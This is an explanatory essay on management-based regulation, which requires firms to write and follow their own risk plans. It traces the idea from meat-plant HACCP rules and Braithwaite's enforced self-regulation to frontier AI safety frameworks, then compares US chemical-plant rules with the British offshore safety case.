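# Management-based regulation of AI: laws that make developers write and follow their own risk plans

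## What does it mean to regulate a firm through its own plan?

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study the hazards its business creates, write a plan for controlling them and, in most versions, follow the plan. The firm chooses which measures to use. Governments have used the approach in food processing, chemical manufacturing, mining, railways and pollution control. More recently, the European Union and several US states, including California and New York, have applied it to the companies that build the most capable AI models.

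*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the article that gave the approach its name, uses American meat plants as one example. Under a planning method called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), each plant has to go through its own production line, find the points where it can remove or reduce contamination, and set a limit for each one, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then has to monitor those points, correct failures and keep records. Government inspectors can read the plan and the records, but the plant itself chooses the control points and limits.

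### Planning, acting and results

Coglianese and Lazer sort regulations by the stage of a firm's work at which the law intervenes. A firm plans, then acts, and its actions have results, both the goods it sells and side effects on other people. A prescriptive rule intervenes when the firm acts, by requiring a particular technology or procedure. A performance standard applies to the results. For example, it may limit how much of a pollutant a factory emits but let the factory choose how to meet the limit. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) finds this idea in the Code of Hammurabi. Management-based regulation intervenes when the firm plans, in the hope that better planning will lead to better actions and so to less harm.

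Unlike a planning duty, a prescriptive rule or performance standard fixes how safe a product or process must be, or which safeguard it must have. The term "substantive standard" covers both kinds of rule.

Another option is liability, where the state sets no requirement in advance but a court makes the firm pay if it causes harm. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies all four approaches by whether a rule commands a means or an end, and whether it targets one component of a problem ("micro") or the whole problem ("macro"). Prescriptive rules are micro-means and performance standards are micro-ends. Management-based rules are macro-means, and *Coglianese NAS Regulatory Design Presentation* gives the sample command "Engage in threat and risk analysis". Liability falls under macro-ends, along with general duties such as keeping a workplace free of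 recognised hazards.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017), people sometimes call management-based rules "performance-based", presumably because both kinds of rule let the firm choose its methods. But an excellent plan doesn't guarantee that a firm will meet a performance standard, and a firm can fulfil its planning duty and still have a terrible accident.

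### Some AI vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Since capability is hard to define in a statute, lawmakers often use training compute instead, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two examples. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses "systemic risk", and a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later rescinded, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>.

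An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, for example by having it try to break into a practice computer network. A safeguard is anything that makes harm less likely, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users send it, limiting who may use it, or protecting its files from theft. Developers connect evaluations to safeguards through capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a document that defines such thresholds. The documents have different names, but the general term is "safety framework", meaning a developer's written plan for assessing and controlling severe risks.

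### One hazard under four laws

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that could help criminals break into computer networks, and a legislature wants to reduce the danger. It could pass any of the hypothetical laws below.

| Type of law | What the developer must do | What an inspector can check | What counts as a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prescriptive rule | Verify the identity of every user and run a specified filter on requests for attack tools | Whether the identity checks and the filter are in place and working | A missing or disabled safeguard, even if no attack follows |
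| Performance standard | Ensure that the model, with its safeguards on, succeeds in no more than 1 in 100 attempts to break into an official test network | The model's score on the test | A score above the limit, however careful the developer was |
| Management-based regulation | Analyse how the model could assist attacks, write a plan with thresholds and safeguards, and follow it | Whether the plan covers the required topics, and whether records and conduct match it | No plan, an inadequate plan, or a departure from the plan |
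| Liability after harm | Nothing specific in advance, but pay compensation if its carelessness leads to damage | Nothing in advance; a court examines the evidence afterwards | Harm that a court traces to the developer's fault |

The prescriptive rule is the easiest to inspect, but the legislature has to know which filter works and keep up as attackers adapt. Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), think prescriptive rules are generally a poor fit for AI because the technology has too many forms and uses and changes too fast. For example, a model can comply with a ban on using race as a variable and still discriminate, because it can learn to do so from data that correlate with race, such as zip codes. They accept prescriptive rules for narrow, well-understood problems. For instance, a law might require a chatbot to give the number of a crisis line when a user asks about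 self-harm.

A performance standard avoids the need to choose the safeguard, but someone has to design a test that captures the harm. A model might fail to break into the official test network and still be very good at writing emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. Someone also has to justify a threshold such as "1 in 100." Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator has nothing to enforce without a measurable answer to how safe is safe enough. The objection is weaker for AI with a single job. Coglianese and Crum see no reason to exempt an AI-assisted braking system from the test that other brakes must pass.

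Liability requires neither kind of knowledge in advance, and it gives the developer a reason to take care. But that incentive depends on whether victims can trace an attack back to the model and whether the developer can pay. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes too weak to make firms behave as society would want, with pollution as the standard example.

Under a management-based law, the developer writes much of the content of its own obligation. Suppose a developer promises in its plan to give access only to vetted security companies if its model breaks into a practice network in more than half of its attempts. If the model succeeds in 60% of attempts and the developer releases it to everyone anyway, the developer is in breach, even if nobody ever misuses the model. If the plan had set the threshold at 90%, the same release would be lawful, unless the regulator had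 the power to reject the plan as inadequate. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models, and only the one that had made the more cautious promise would be in breach.

So the effect of management-based regulation depends heavily on what the law requires a plan to contain and what the state can do about a weak one.

### What a planning duty usually contains

Most planning duties follow a cycle that management writers call "plan-do-check-act". The developer in the example would begin with a hazard analysis, in which staff list the ways an attacker might use the model and run evaluations to see how much it helps. They might also hire people to play the attacker and look for ways around the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. The plan would then specify the thresholds, the safeguards for each, and who decides on a release. Coglianese and Lazer add that regulators commonly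 require plans to cover staff training and procedures for correcting problems.

The developer then has to carry out the plan, even when that delays a profitable product. It keeps records of its tests and decisions, because an inspector who visits occasionally has few other ways of knowing what happened between visits. It reviews the plan at intervals, or when something changes, such as when a new model has abilities that the old analysis did not consider. It may also have to disclose the plan, the test results or both.

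Coglianese and Lazer classify disclosure rules by purpose. They treat rules meant to inform buyers, such as food labeling, as a separate kind of regulation. But if a rule makes a firm collect and publish figures so that its managers will notice a problem and act on it, they consider it an elementary form of management-based regulation. They reserve the full form for laws that also make the firm develop plans and procedures from what it has learned.

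### The choices that vary between laws

Coglianese and Lazer think the most significant choice is whether the law requires the firm to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. HACCP requires both. The Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to write a plan for using less, but not to follow it. Its drafters expected many firms to find savings and pursue them out of self-interest. Under a law like this, the AI developer that ignored its own 50% threshold would have committed no offence.

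Laws also differ in how much detail they demand. The Massachusetts regulations require a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options, while the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight subjects that a plant's operating procedures must address, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Vague wording leaves inspectors unsure what to enforce and lets firms exploit the ambiguity. Adding detail makes a rule easier to enforce but takes away the flexibility that was the reason for choosing this kind of law. Some regulators keep the binding rule general and put the detail in non-binding guidance, although firms may come to treat the guidance as binding too.

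The state can approve each plan before the firm uses it, keep plans on file without approving them, or look at them only during an inspection or after an accident. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance and the United States did not. They attributed this difference largely to the two agencies' resources. Early review is most useful where the criteria for a good plan are unclear, or where firms might otherwise treat planning as a formality. It becomes too expensive when an agency has thousands of sites to cover. Few firms develop frontier AI, so the number of plans should be less of an obstacle, but reviewers would still need the expertise to judge them.

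Whether a plan is made public is a separate question from whether a regulator must approve it. Massachusetts treats toxics plans as the firm's confidential property, so neighbours cannot read them and put pressure on the firm. Other management-based laws require firms to publish their plans and the results of audits. Coglianese and Crum leave open whether AI test results should go only to the regulator or also to the public.

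The state must also decide who checks the firm and how often. US meat plants have government inspectors on site continuously, while fish processors at the time of Coglianese and Lazer's study saw one about once a year. Under some laws, private auditors do the checking. This saves public money and can bring in specialists. But if the firm chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and the regulator must then watch both the auditor and the firm.

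Finally, a legislature can add substantive standards to the planning duty. The US Department of Agriculture did this for meat by setting limits on *E. coli* and *Salmonella* alongside the HACCP requirement. The National Academies found that rules requiring management systems usually operate together with rules aimed at specific sources of risk.

### Enforced self-regulation, meta-regulation and voluntary commitments

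Several terms describe similar arrangements, and scholars do not use them consistently. The oldest of the main terms is enforced self-regulation, in which a firm writes its own rules and the state can enforce those rules against it. Braithwaite (1982) proposed it in *Enforced Self-Regulation* as a remedy for corporate crime.

Braithwaite started from the view that companies can often inspect themselves better than governments can. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. But companies that can regulate themselves are not necessarily willing to, and Braithwaite thought they would commonly ignore internal recommendations that cost them money over the long run.

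Under the proposed solution, each company would write rules suited to its own circumstances, and an agency would approve them or send them back after hearing from citizens' groups. The agency could not approve rules below the legislature's minimum standards. The company would pay for its own independent inspection group, and government inspectors would mainly audit that group. If management overruled the group, the group's director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Violations of the company's rules would be punishable by law.

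Management-based regulation is the broader category. It can include all of these features, but a law still counts if it doesn't require prior approval of the plan, set a statutory minimum or even oblige the firm to follow the plan.

Meta-regulation has a less settled meaning. Grabosky (2017), in *Meta-regulation*, traces the term to at least 1983, when one writer used it for cost-benefit analysis of government rules and others for an agency's role in regulating an industry's self-regulation. The second sense, state oversight of how firms regulate themselves, is the relevant one for AI law. Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, uses the term for state supervision of a company's internal systems of responsibility, and wants those systems to be open to influence from outside groups as well as officials. Coglianese (2020), in *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*,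 treats it as roughly a synonym for management-based regulation. Gilad's *It runs in the family* (2010) groups all three as "process-oriented regulation". The terms overlap, but management-based regulation describes what the law demands of the firm, while meta-regulation describes the job this leaves for the state.

Voluntary commitments can look the same on paper as plans required by law. A company may sincerely analyse its hazards and publish a detailed plan without any legal requirement to do so. But without such a requirement, no regulator can penalise a company that has no plan or abandons the one it has. AI safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Twelve companies had published such frameworks by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls them the most detailed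 form of voluntary risk management that organisations use, though it adds that they vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability. They also influenced the binding rules that followed in the European Union, California and New York, so legislators there were partly working from documents that the regulated companies had written.

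## When should a required plan make a firm safer?

Requiring a firm to plan for risks can make it safer in two ways. Managers may find a hazard or a cheap remedy they would otherwise have missed, and the state gets a written promise it can enforce. How much the requirement helps depends on what the firm would lose in an accident and what the regulator can check. Scholars worked out most of this theory between 1982 and 2003, starting with a criminologist's proposal for catching more corporate offenders.

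### From company rules to meta-regulation

The criminologist Braithwaite thought that a legislature writing one rule for every company would usually make it vague or enormous. In accounting, for example, most countries required accounts to be "true and fair" or to follow accepted standards, and a company accused of breaking such a rule could easily find an eminent accountant to defend its methods. A detailed rule would not have suited both a bank and a backyard business. But if each company wrote its own accounting rules and an agency ratified them, the rules could be short and specific, and breaking them would be an offence.

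Company rules could also change faster than government rules. When researchers discover that an industrial chemical causes cancer, a government may spend years drafting a rule that suits every affected industry. Under enforced self-regulation, it could immediately tell all the companies to write stricter rules. Most would be following their new rules while the agency argued with the reluctant ones. Braithwaite also expected managers to take rules more seriously if they had written them.

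Breaking a rule that a company wrote for itself can lead to prison. US coal mines already had to write roof-support plans and get the government's approval. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to sixty days in prison for not following the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other case in which an executive had gone to prison for breaking privately written rules.

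Mine safety officials told Braithwaite that most plans took only a couple of person-days to approve, although an innovative plan could take thirty. For about 90% of dust-control plans, the company just filled in a questionnaire from the agency. That took little work, but it suggests that most of those plans were not very carefully tailored to the mine.

Braithwaite had no satisfactory answer to the objection that company lawyers would spend more time on the rules than any official could, and would slip in provisions that the agency didn't fully understand. The best reply was that companies already exploit loopholes in general rules, and that short rules about one company should have fewer. Braithwaite also wanted some limits to be national and non-negotiable. A mine that couldn't meet the legal limit on coal dust, for example, should go out of business.

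Ayres and Braithwaite revised the proposal for a chapter of *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book best known for its "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts at the base of the pyramid by trying to persuade a firm to comply. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, then criminal prosecution, and finally suspending or revoking the firm's licence. Persuasion should settle most cases because the harsher sanctions are available if it fails. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic will rarely dare to use it, and firms know this. A second pyramid applies the same idea to whole industries. The government begins by trusting an industry to regulate itself, and moves to enforced self-regulation and then to direct commands if the industry abuses that trust.

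In *The Open Corporation* (2002), Parker developed the idea of meta-regulation, asking what makes a company's self-regulation effective and how the state can hold the company responsible for it. This line of work treats a firm's internal management as the thing to regulate. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, contrast it with an older view of the firm as a "black box" that weighs the likely penalty and responds.

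### Where a planning duty should beat other rules

Coglianese and Lazer asked in 2003 when a government should prefer a planning duty to a prescriptive rule or a performance standard. They assume that a firm can usually work out how to prevent harm more easily than the government can, because it knows its own staff and equipment. But the firm may have little reason to do the work or to share what it learns. The government therefore has to choose the kind of rule that makes the best use of the firm's knowledge, given what the government itself is able to find out.

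Their answer depends on how much it costs to measure the results and how much firms' methods vary, both between firms and over time. If a regulator can cheaply measure a factory's emissions, it can set a limit and leave the rest to the factory. If most firms operate in similar ways and their technology is stable, the regulator can study the industry and prescribe a good technology.

| | Firms are alike and technology is stable | Firms differ or technology keeps changing |
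| --- | --- | --- |
| Results are cheap to measure | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
| Results are costly to measure | Prescriptive rule | Management-based regulation |

Food processing and chemical manufacturing belong in the bottom right. The US Food and Drug Administration observed that even juice makers with similar products differ in their ingredients, techniques and buildings. Laboratory tests can detect bacteria in meat, but the meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Coglianese and Lazer knew of no simple test for whether chemicals are handled safely, and accidents are too rare to serve as one. There were also many sites to check, with one US rule on chemical accidents covering more than 25,000 facilities and another more than 15,000.

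The table shows where the alternatives do badly, but it doesn't show that planning does well. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the conditions that keep a government from writing a good prescriptive rule or performance standard may also keep it from recognising good management. An official who can't tell which filter an AI developer should use might also be unable to judge the developer's analysis of filters. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, think that such strategies can produce positive results, but that the results are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for environmental protection to depend mainly on them.

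### A small model of the firm's incentives

Suppose a safety measure costs *c* and prevents an expected harm of *h*, the probability of the harm times the damage it would do. The firm bears a share *s* of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own property, and other people bear the rest. A firm that counts only its own costs adopts the measure when *c* < *s* × *h*, but society as a whole benefits whenever *c* < *h*.

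If *h* is 20 and *s* is 0.2, the firm's own expected loss is 4. The firm will adopt a measure that costs 1 but decline one that costs 5, even though the second would leave society better off by 15. In general, the firm will decline any measure that costs between 4 and 20, even though each would make society better off.

This assumes that the firm knows its options, but it has to look for them, and looking costs money. Suppose nobody at the firm has thought of the measure costing 1, which would leave the firm better off by 3. If an investigation costs 1 and managers see only a one-in-five chance of finding something this good, the expected gain from investigating is 0.6, which is less than the cost, so they don't investigate. If a law requires them to investigate, they will adopt the measure once they find it, without any further pressure.

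Coglianese and Lazer understand the Massachusetts toxics law this way. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, although the law did not require them to.

Sometimes a firm's senior managers don't know about a hazard that could ruin it. Allied Chemical made a profit of about $600,000 a year from a pesticide called Kepone. After the company illegally discharged it into the James River in Virginia, the fines, settlements and other costs came to almost $30 million, about fifty years of that profit. According to Braithwaite, the chief executive did not know what Kepone was until the scandal broke. Allied had a strong financial reason to stop the pollution, so a serious hazard analysis that reached senior managers might have been enough to make it stop.

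It is harder to get the firm to adopt the measure that costs 5. The firm may find it through the same investigation, but would spend 5 to save itself 4. A duty to follow the plan doesn't help much, because the firm can leave the measure out of the plan and still comply.

| Measure, if it prevents an expected harm of 20 | Law requires a plan | Law also requires the firm to follow the plan | A reviewer can also reject the plan |
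| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs 1 | Firm adopts it once found | Firm adopts it once found | Firm adopts it once found |
| Costs 5 | Firm finds it and declines it | Firm leaves it out of the plan | Firm adopts it if the reviewer knows about it and insists |
| Costs 25 | Firm declines it, as society would want | Firm leaves it out of the plan | Firm declines it unless the reviewer misjudges its value |

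A firm might still put the measure costing 5 in its plan, perhaps to reassure customers or because it underestimated the cost. The penalty must then be big enough to make the firm keep its promise. Breaking the promise saves the firm 5 but adds 4 to its own expected losses, so it gains 1, and the expected penalty must be greater than that. If the regulator catches one breach in ten, the fine must exceed 10, or 110 for a measure costing 15. In symbols, the chance of detection multiplied by the fine must exceed *c* − *s* × *h*.

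Liability can also shrink the gap. If courts made the firm bear 30% of the harm instead of 20%, its expected loss would rise to 6, and it would voluntarily adopt the measure costing 5 but not one costing 7.

A law that enforced voluntary plans but did not require planning could lead firms to plan less. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so it should be willing to spend up to $100,000 on planning. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will then force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The firm would then expect to lose $100,000, before paying for the planning itself, so it would rather not plan.

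Making planning compulsory only partly solves this, because a firm can still plan superficially or omit an expensive discovery from its records. The hazards that only the firm's own experts could find are also the easiest to hide from an inspector. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that the regulator needs access to the firm's data and enough technical skill to judge whether the plan fits it. They mention whistleblower protection and penalties for falsifying data as ways to keep the evidence reliable.

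They think the most common case is also the most demanding one, in which a firm has too little reason to plan properly or to act on what it finds. In food processing, for instance, investigators often can't trace contamination to a particular plant, so the plant responsible bears only a small share of the harm.

The model is limited because it treats a company as a single decision-maker weighing costs and benefits. Braithwaite, who had interviewed executives across the pharmaceutical industry, found many companies where compliance staff often won arguments against executives who wanted to put profits ahead of safety. The staff's prestige and promotions depended on finding problems. A planning duty can strengthen their position by giving them a formal occasion to raise a problem and a document that records the answer. So a company may sometimes adopt the measure costing 5 even when its shareholders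 would be slightly better off without it. I would be wary of a law that relied on this, because management usually controls the compliance staff's hiring and budget.

### The case that AI meets the conditions

In two works from 2025, Coglianese and Crum make the fullest case for applying the approach to AI. One of them, *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. A regulator can describe a good scalpel in detail because surgeons use it for one kind of job, but nobody can list in advance everything people will do with a thirty-tool pocketknife, and a general-purpose model has far more uses.

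Because AI has many uses, it poses many kinds of danger. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum cite a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that lists more than 1,000 AI risks. In one of their examples, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which seems harmless. If the restaurant then lets the same model answer questions about allergens, a wrong answer could kill a customer. A performance standard for taking orders would not cover that danger.

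AI also changes quickly, which matters because Coglianese and Lazer's condition covers change over time. Developers retrain and update their models, and small differences in the data or training process can alter how a model behaves. Even developers are often surprised by what their models can do. Coglianese and Crum doubt that a regulator could foresee problems that the developers did not, or keep a detailed rule up to date.

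Finally, the results are hard to measure. Some harms are difficult to define, and others are practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. Even where a test exists, a developer can score well on it without doing much to reduce the danger. Coglianese and Crum see similar problems with making developers publish test results, since ordinary customers may not understand them. Liability has the advantage that nobody has to predict the harm. But a court would have to decide whether to blame the developer, the supplier of the training data, the company that adapted the model or the person who used it, and whether any of them could have foreseen what happened.

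Coglianese and Crum conclude that management-based regulation is arguably the only strategy that can deal with this much variety. They would make the duties stricter for more dangerous systems. For example, a developer whose methods had already caused trouble might have to monitor its models more often, disclose more test results or get the regulator's approval for its plan.

One of Coglianese and Crum's examples is a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving car detected a woman crossing a dark street 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but failed to work out what she was or whether their paths would cross. The person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on a phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have recommended more testing at night. That is plausible, but it is easy to name the missing test after the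 accident. The example also depends on outside review, which a planning duty doesn't necessarily include.

Firms are better placed than regulators to understand the dangers of their products, but Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that their argument also assumes firms have "the right incentives". They add that regulators will need money, technical tools and very capable staff, and warn that firms may relax their efforts if nobody is watching.

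### Do frontier developers fit the theory?

Much of this case concerns AI in general, including its use in cars, chatbots and hiring software. Laws on frontier AI are narrower. They target severe risks from the most capable models, which fit the theory less well in several ways.

These laws cover very few firms. Coglianese and Lazer had in mind tens of thousands of different factories, which no agency could study one by one. If there are only a handful of developers, a government could send specialists to each and perhaps learn enough to write specific rules.

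Supporters of planning can reply that even a small industry may change too fast for specific rules. A safeguard that suits this year's models may be useless against next year's methods of attack, and the models' uses are just as varied whether five companies or five hundred build them. With so few plans to read, a government could also review each one in advance, so the objection seems to support a stricter planning duty more than abandoning planning.

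Coglianese and Lazer also note that a government can apply their two conditions to each part of a problem separately. Protecting a model's files from theft, for instance, has a lot in common with protecting other valuable data, so a legislature might be able to prescribe some of the measures. Predicting how criminals could misuse a new model is much less familiar, so a planning duty makes more sense there.

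A more serious difficulty is that the worst harms would fall mostly on outsiders. A food company that makes its customers ill will soon lose them, but if criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's network, most of the victims may never have dealt with the developer. Since a company can't lose more than it is worth, its share of the harm also gets smaller as the disaster gets bigger. A developer worth $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of a $1 trillion catastrophe and at most a hundredth of a $10 trillion one.

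Developers do have other reasons to be careful. A disaster could harm a company's own managers and employees, destroy its reputation, or lead the government to shut it down. But the threat of bankruptcy is the same whether the disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion, so it gives the company no additional reason to prevent the larger one.

Another reply is that a developer with little to lose also has a reason to disobey a prescriptive rule or cheat on a performance test. This is true, but an inspector can check compliance with those rules against a fixed requirement. Under a planning duty, a developer can weaken the requirement while writing it. The reply answers the objection only if the law sets a minimum, as Braithwaite proposed, or if someone outside the company can reject a weak plan.

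Competition widens the gap in the model. Suppose a safety test costs a developer 3 in staff time and equipment and spares it an expected loss of 4. The developer would run the test. But if the test also delays a release and a rival wins customers worth 2 in the meantime, the total cost is 5 and the developer skips it. Braithwaite described similar pressure in drug companies. When a product was in short supply and major customers threatened to switch to a competitor, a marketing manager might press the quality control manager to pass a batch that was almost good enough.

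If every developer had to run the test, none would gain by skipping it. A prescriptive rule can require this directly, but a planning duty alone can't, because each developer chooses its own tests and the most cautious one may still lose customers. Common minimum requirements would help, though only against rivals subject to the same law. Publishing the plans might also help if customers prefer careful developers, but it could equally show a cautious company how little its rivals have promised.

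Competitors can sometimes make an industry safer by checking one another's products. Two rivals of the drug company Richardson-Merrell tested its drug MER/29 and found it dangerous. They warned only Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them. Braithwaite thought an industry body that received such warnings might have prevented the disaster that followed. AI developers could test one another's public models in the same way, and a regulator could give them somewhere to report what they find.

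The last difficulty is that catastrophes are rare, so nobody gets much feedback. A food plant can test its products every week and change its plan if it keeps finding bacteria, but a developer can't learn about catastrophes this way. If five developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that they would all get through ten years without one would be about 60%. If better plans cut the annual risk to 0.1%, the chance would be about 95%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the plans were good.

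Smaller failures can provide some of the missing feedback. Coglianese and Crum point to the US aviation regulator's anonymous system for reporting dangerous behaviour by pilots, and to a private organisation that already collects reports of AI incidents. They suggest a central system with mandatory reporting, so that developers and regulators can see whether separate incidents have a common cause. Evaluations can also reveal dangerous abilities before anyone is hurt. Learning from minor incidents works well if catastrophes have the same causes. Otherwise, a developer could fix every reported problem without reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

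Other kinds of rule have the same difficulty. A legislature that limits a model to one success in 100 attempts on a test network also has to guess whether the limit would prevent a catastrophe. Coglianese and Lazer list accident prevention among the problems for which management-based regulation may be the best available approach, partly because the government often has no clear measure of safety until a disaster happens. But when accidents are this rare, a regulator can't wait for them to find out which plans are weak. It has to judge the developer's reasoning and evidence beforehand, and it needs the authority to demand changes.

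## What did safety plans do in chemical plants and on offshore platforms?

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 in 1988. The United States later required chemical plants to plan for major accidents, and Britain required the same of offshore platforms. The plans cover similar topics, but a US chemical plant can operate without any official having read its hazard analysis, while a British platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its plan.

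### US chemical plants

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued its process safety management standard in 1992. It applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic, reactive or flammable chemicals. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires the employer to first collect information about the chemicals, the equipment and the safe limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. A team then carries out a "process hazard analysis". The team must include at least one person with experience of the process and one who knows the method of analysis.

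One of the permitted methods is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The team goes through the plant's diagrams section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure, temperature or level were higher or lower than intended. Suppose it has reached a refinery tower that separates liquids by boiling them. The record for one hazard might look like this:

| Step | What the team writes |
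| --- | --- |
| Deviation | The liquid level in the tower is too high |
| Cause | Operators keep pumping liquid in while the outlet valve is closed |
| Consequence | Liquid overflows through the relief system, forms a cloud of flammable vapour and explodes |
| Existing safeguards | A level gauge and a high-level alarm |
| Action item | Fit a separate sensor that stops the pump automatically; the engineering manager to finish by 1 June |

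Only the last line changes anything in the plant. The employer has to resolve each recommendation in a timely manner, document the decision, schedule any work and tell the employees it affects. But the employer can resolve a recommendation by rejecting it. The manager could turn down the new sensor and record that the existing alarm is good enough. A team must update the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must audit its own compliance at least every three years.

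The standard doesn't require the employer to send any of this to OSHA. Workers and their representatives have a right to see the analysis, but an official will probably read it only during an inspection or after an accident. If OSHA then finds a breach, it can fine the employer and order it to correct the problem.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added its Risk Management Program in 1996, under a law that *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* traces to the Bhopal disaster. OSHA's standard protects workers, while EPA's rule mainly protects people and the environment outside the plant. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017) explains that a plant must assess what a release could do, take steps to prevent one, prepare an emergency response and send EPA a summary called the "risk management plan". According to EPA's guidance in *Risk Management Plan*,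 the summary must include a worst-case scenario and the plant's accidents over the past five years. The duties are lightest for processes whose worst-case release would not reach the public.

EPA can learn from the summary that a plant has analysed its hazards, but not much about how well it did. EPA can audit a plan, require corrections and seek penalties for violations. The plant doesn't have to wait for EPA's approval before it operates.

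### The British safety case

The Piper Alpha fire started after workers restarted a pump that had been under maintenance, and flammable condensate leaked out. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to Oil & Gas Journal (1990), his report sharply criticised the platform's operator, Occidental, and the Department of Energy's safety inspectors. It recommended giving the inspectors' job to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated large industrial plants on land.

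The first of Cullen's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that something is safe enough for a stated use. Parliament's new regulations took effect in 1993, and from 30 November 1995 it was illegal to operate an installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its case.

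The operator, or the owner of a mobile rig, writes the case. The company must show that its management system is adequate and that it has reduced, or will reduce, the risk from major accidents to the lowest level that is "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means adopting a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company can't decline a measure just because most of the benefit goes to other people. The operator would have to adopt the measure in the earlier example, which costs 5 and prevents an expected harm of 20. The law therefore combines a planning duty with a general substantive standard, which gives HSE a reason to reject a weak plan.

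| | OSHA standard | EPA programme | Offshore safety case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the plan? | The employer | The plant's owner or operator | The installation's operator or owner |
| Who reads it? | Workers; OSHA if it inspects | EPA receives a summary | HSE specialists assess the whole case |
| Must the regulator accept it before operation? | No | No | Yes |
| What can follow a breach? | Fines and orders to correct the problem | Required corrections and penalties | Refusal of the case, orders to improve or stop work, prosecution |

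HSE's specialists discuss their concerns informally with the company and then, if necessary, send a written "issue note". If the note is in the most serious category, the company has to resolve the issue before HSE will accept the safety case. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) counted 13 notes in this category by March 1995, and 575 in the next category, where the issue might prevent acceptance.

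Most of these exchanges were about the document. In a sample of cases, around 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements in equipment or management. Another 45% led the company to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45% led it only to supply more information. Some of the improvements were substantial, with estimated costs from about £10,000 to £8 million. One floating platform got six new mooring lines. After failing to show that the risks to people on board were tolerable, the owner of a drilling rig withdrew its case and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

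*U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that by 1996 HSE had accepted 225 safety cases and refused none, although it accepted many only after companies promised improvements. The lack of refusals could mean that HSE was lenient, or that companies fixed the problems or withdrew, as the owner of the drilling rig did, before HSE made a final decision. HSE thought the indirect effect of its reviews might be larger than the direct one, because companies that expect a critical reader prepare more carefully. That is plausible, but HSE admitted that it couldn't easily measure the indirect effect.

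Researchers at Aberdeen University, working for HSE, estimated that companies would spend about £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on the safety case regulations by the end of 1995. Managers at the 21 companies surveyed mostly supported the idea but complained about bureaucracy. In a separate survey of 1,102 offshore workers, 72% felt more confident about how risk was managed because every installation would need an accepted safety case. But more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote the cases, so probably many of the workers the cases were meant to protect had little to do with them.

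### Did accidents become less common?

Every plant in the EPA programme has to file its accident history along with its plan. The histories EPA collected between 1999 and 2001 are useful as a baseline, but they can't show whether the plans worked, because the first plans were not due until June 1999 and most of the accidents happened before plants had to have them. It is also hard to find a comparison group, because the rule applied to all plants with enough of the listed chemicals at the same time.

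*Drivers of accident preparedness and safety*, a preliminary assessment of the programme by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, used accident data from 1994 to 2000. Members of the same team later wrote that the available data did not seem to support the large drop in accidents predicted for the OSHA and EPA rules. The plans may still have prevented some accidents, because accidents might have become more common without them, for instance if plants were producing more. When EPA amended the rule in 2017, it described the existing version as effective, but it was assessing its own programme and so was not the most neutral judge.

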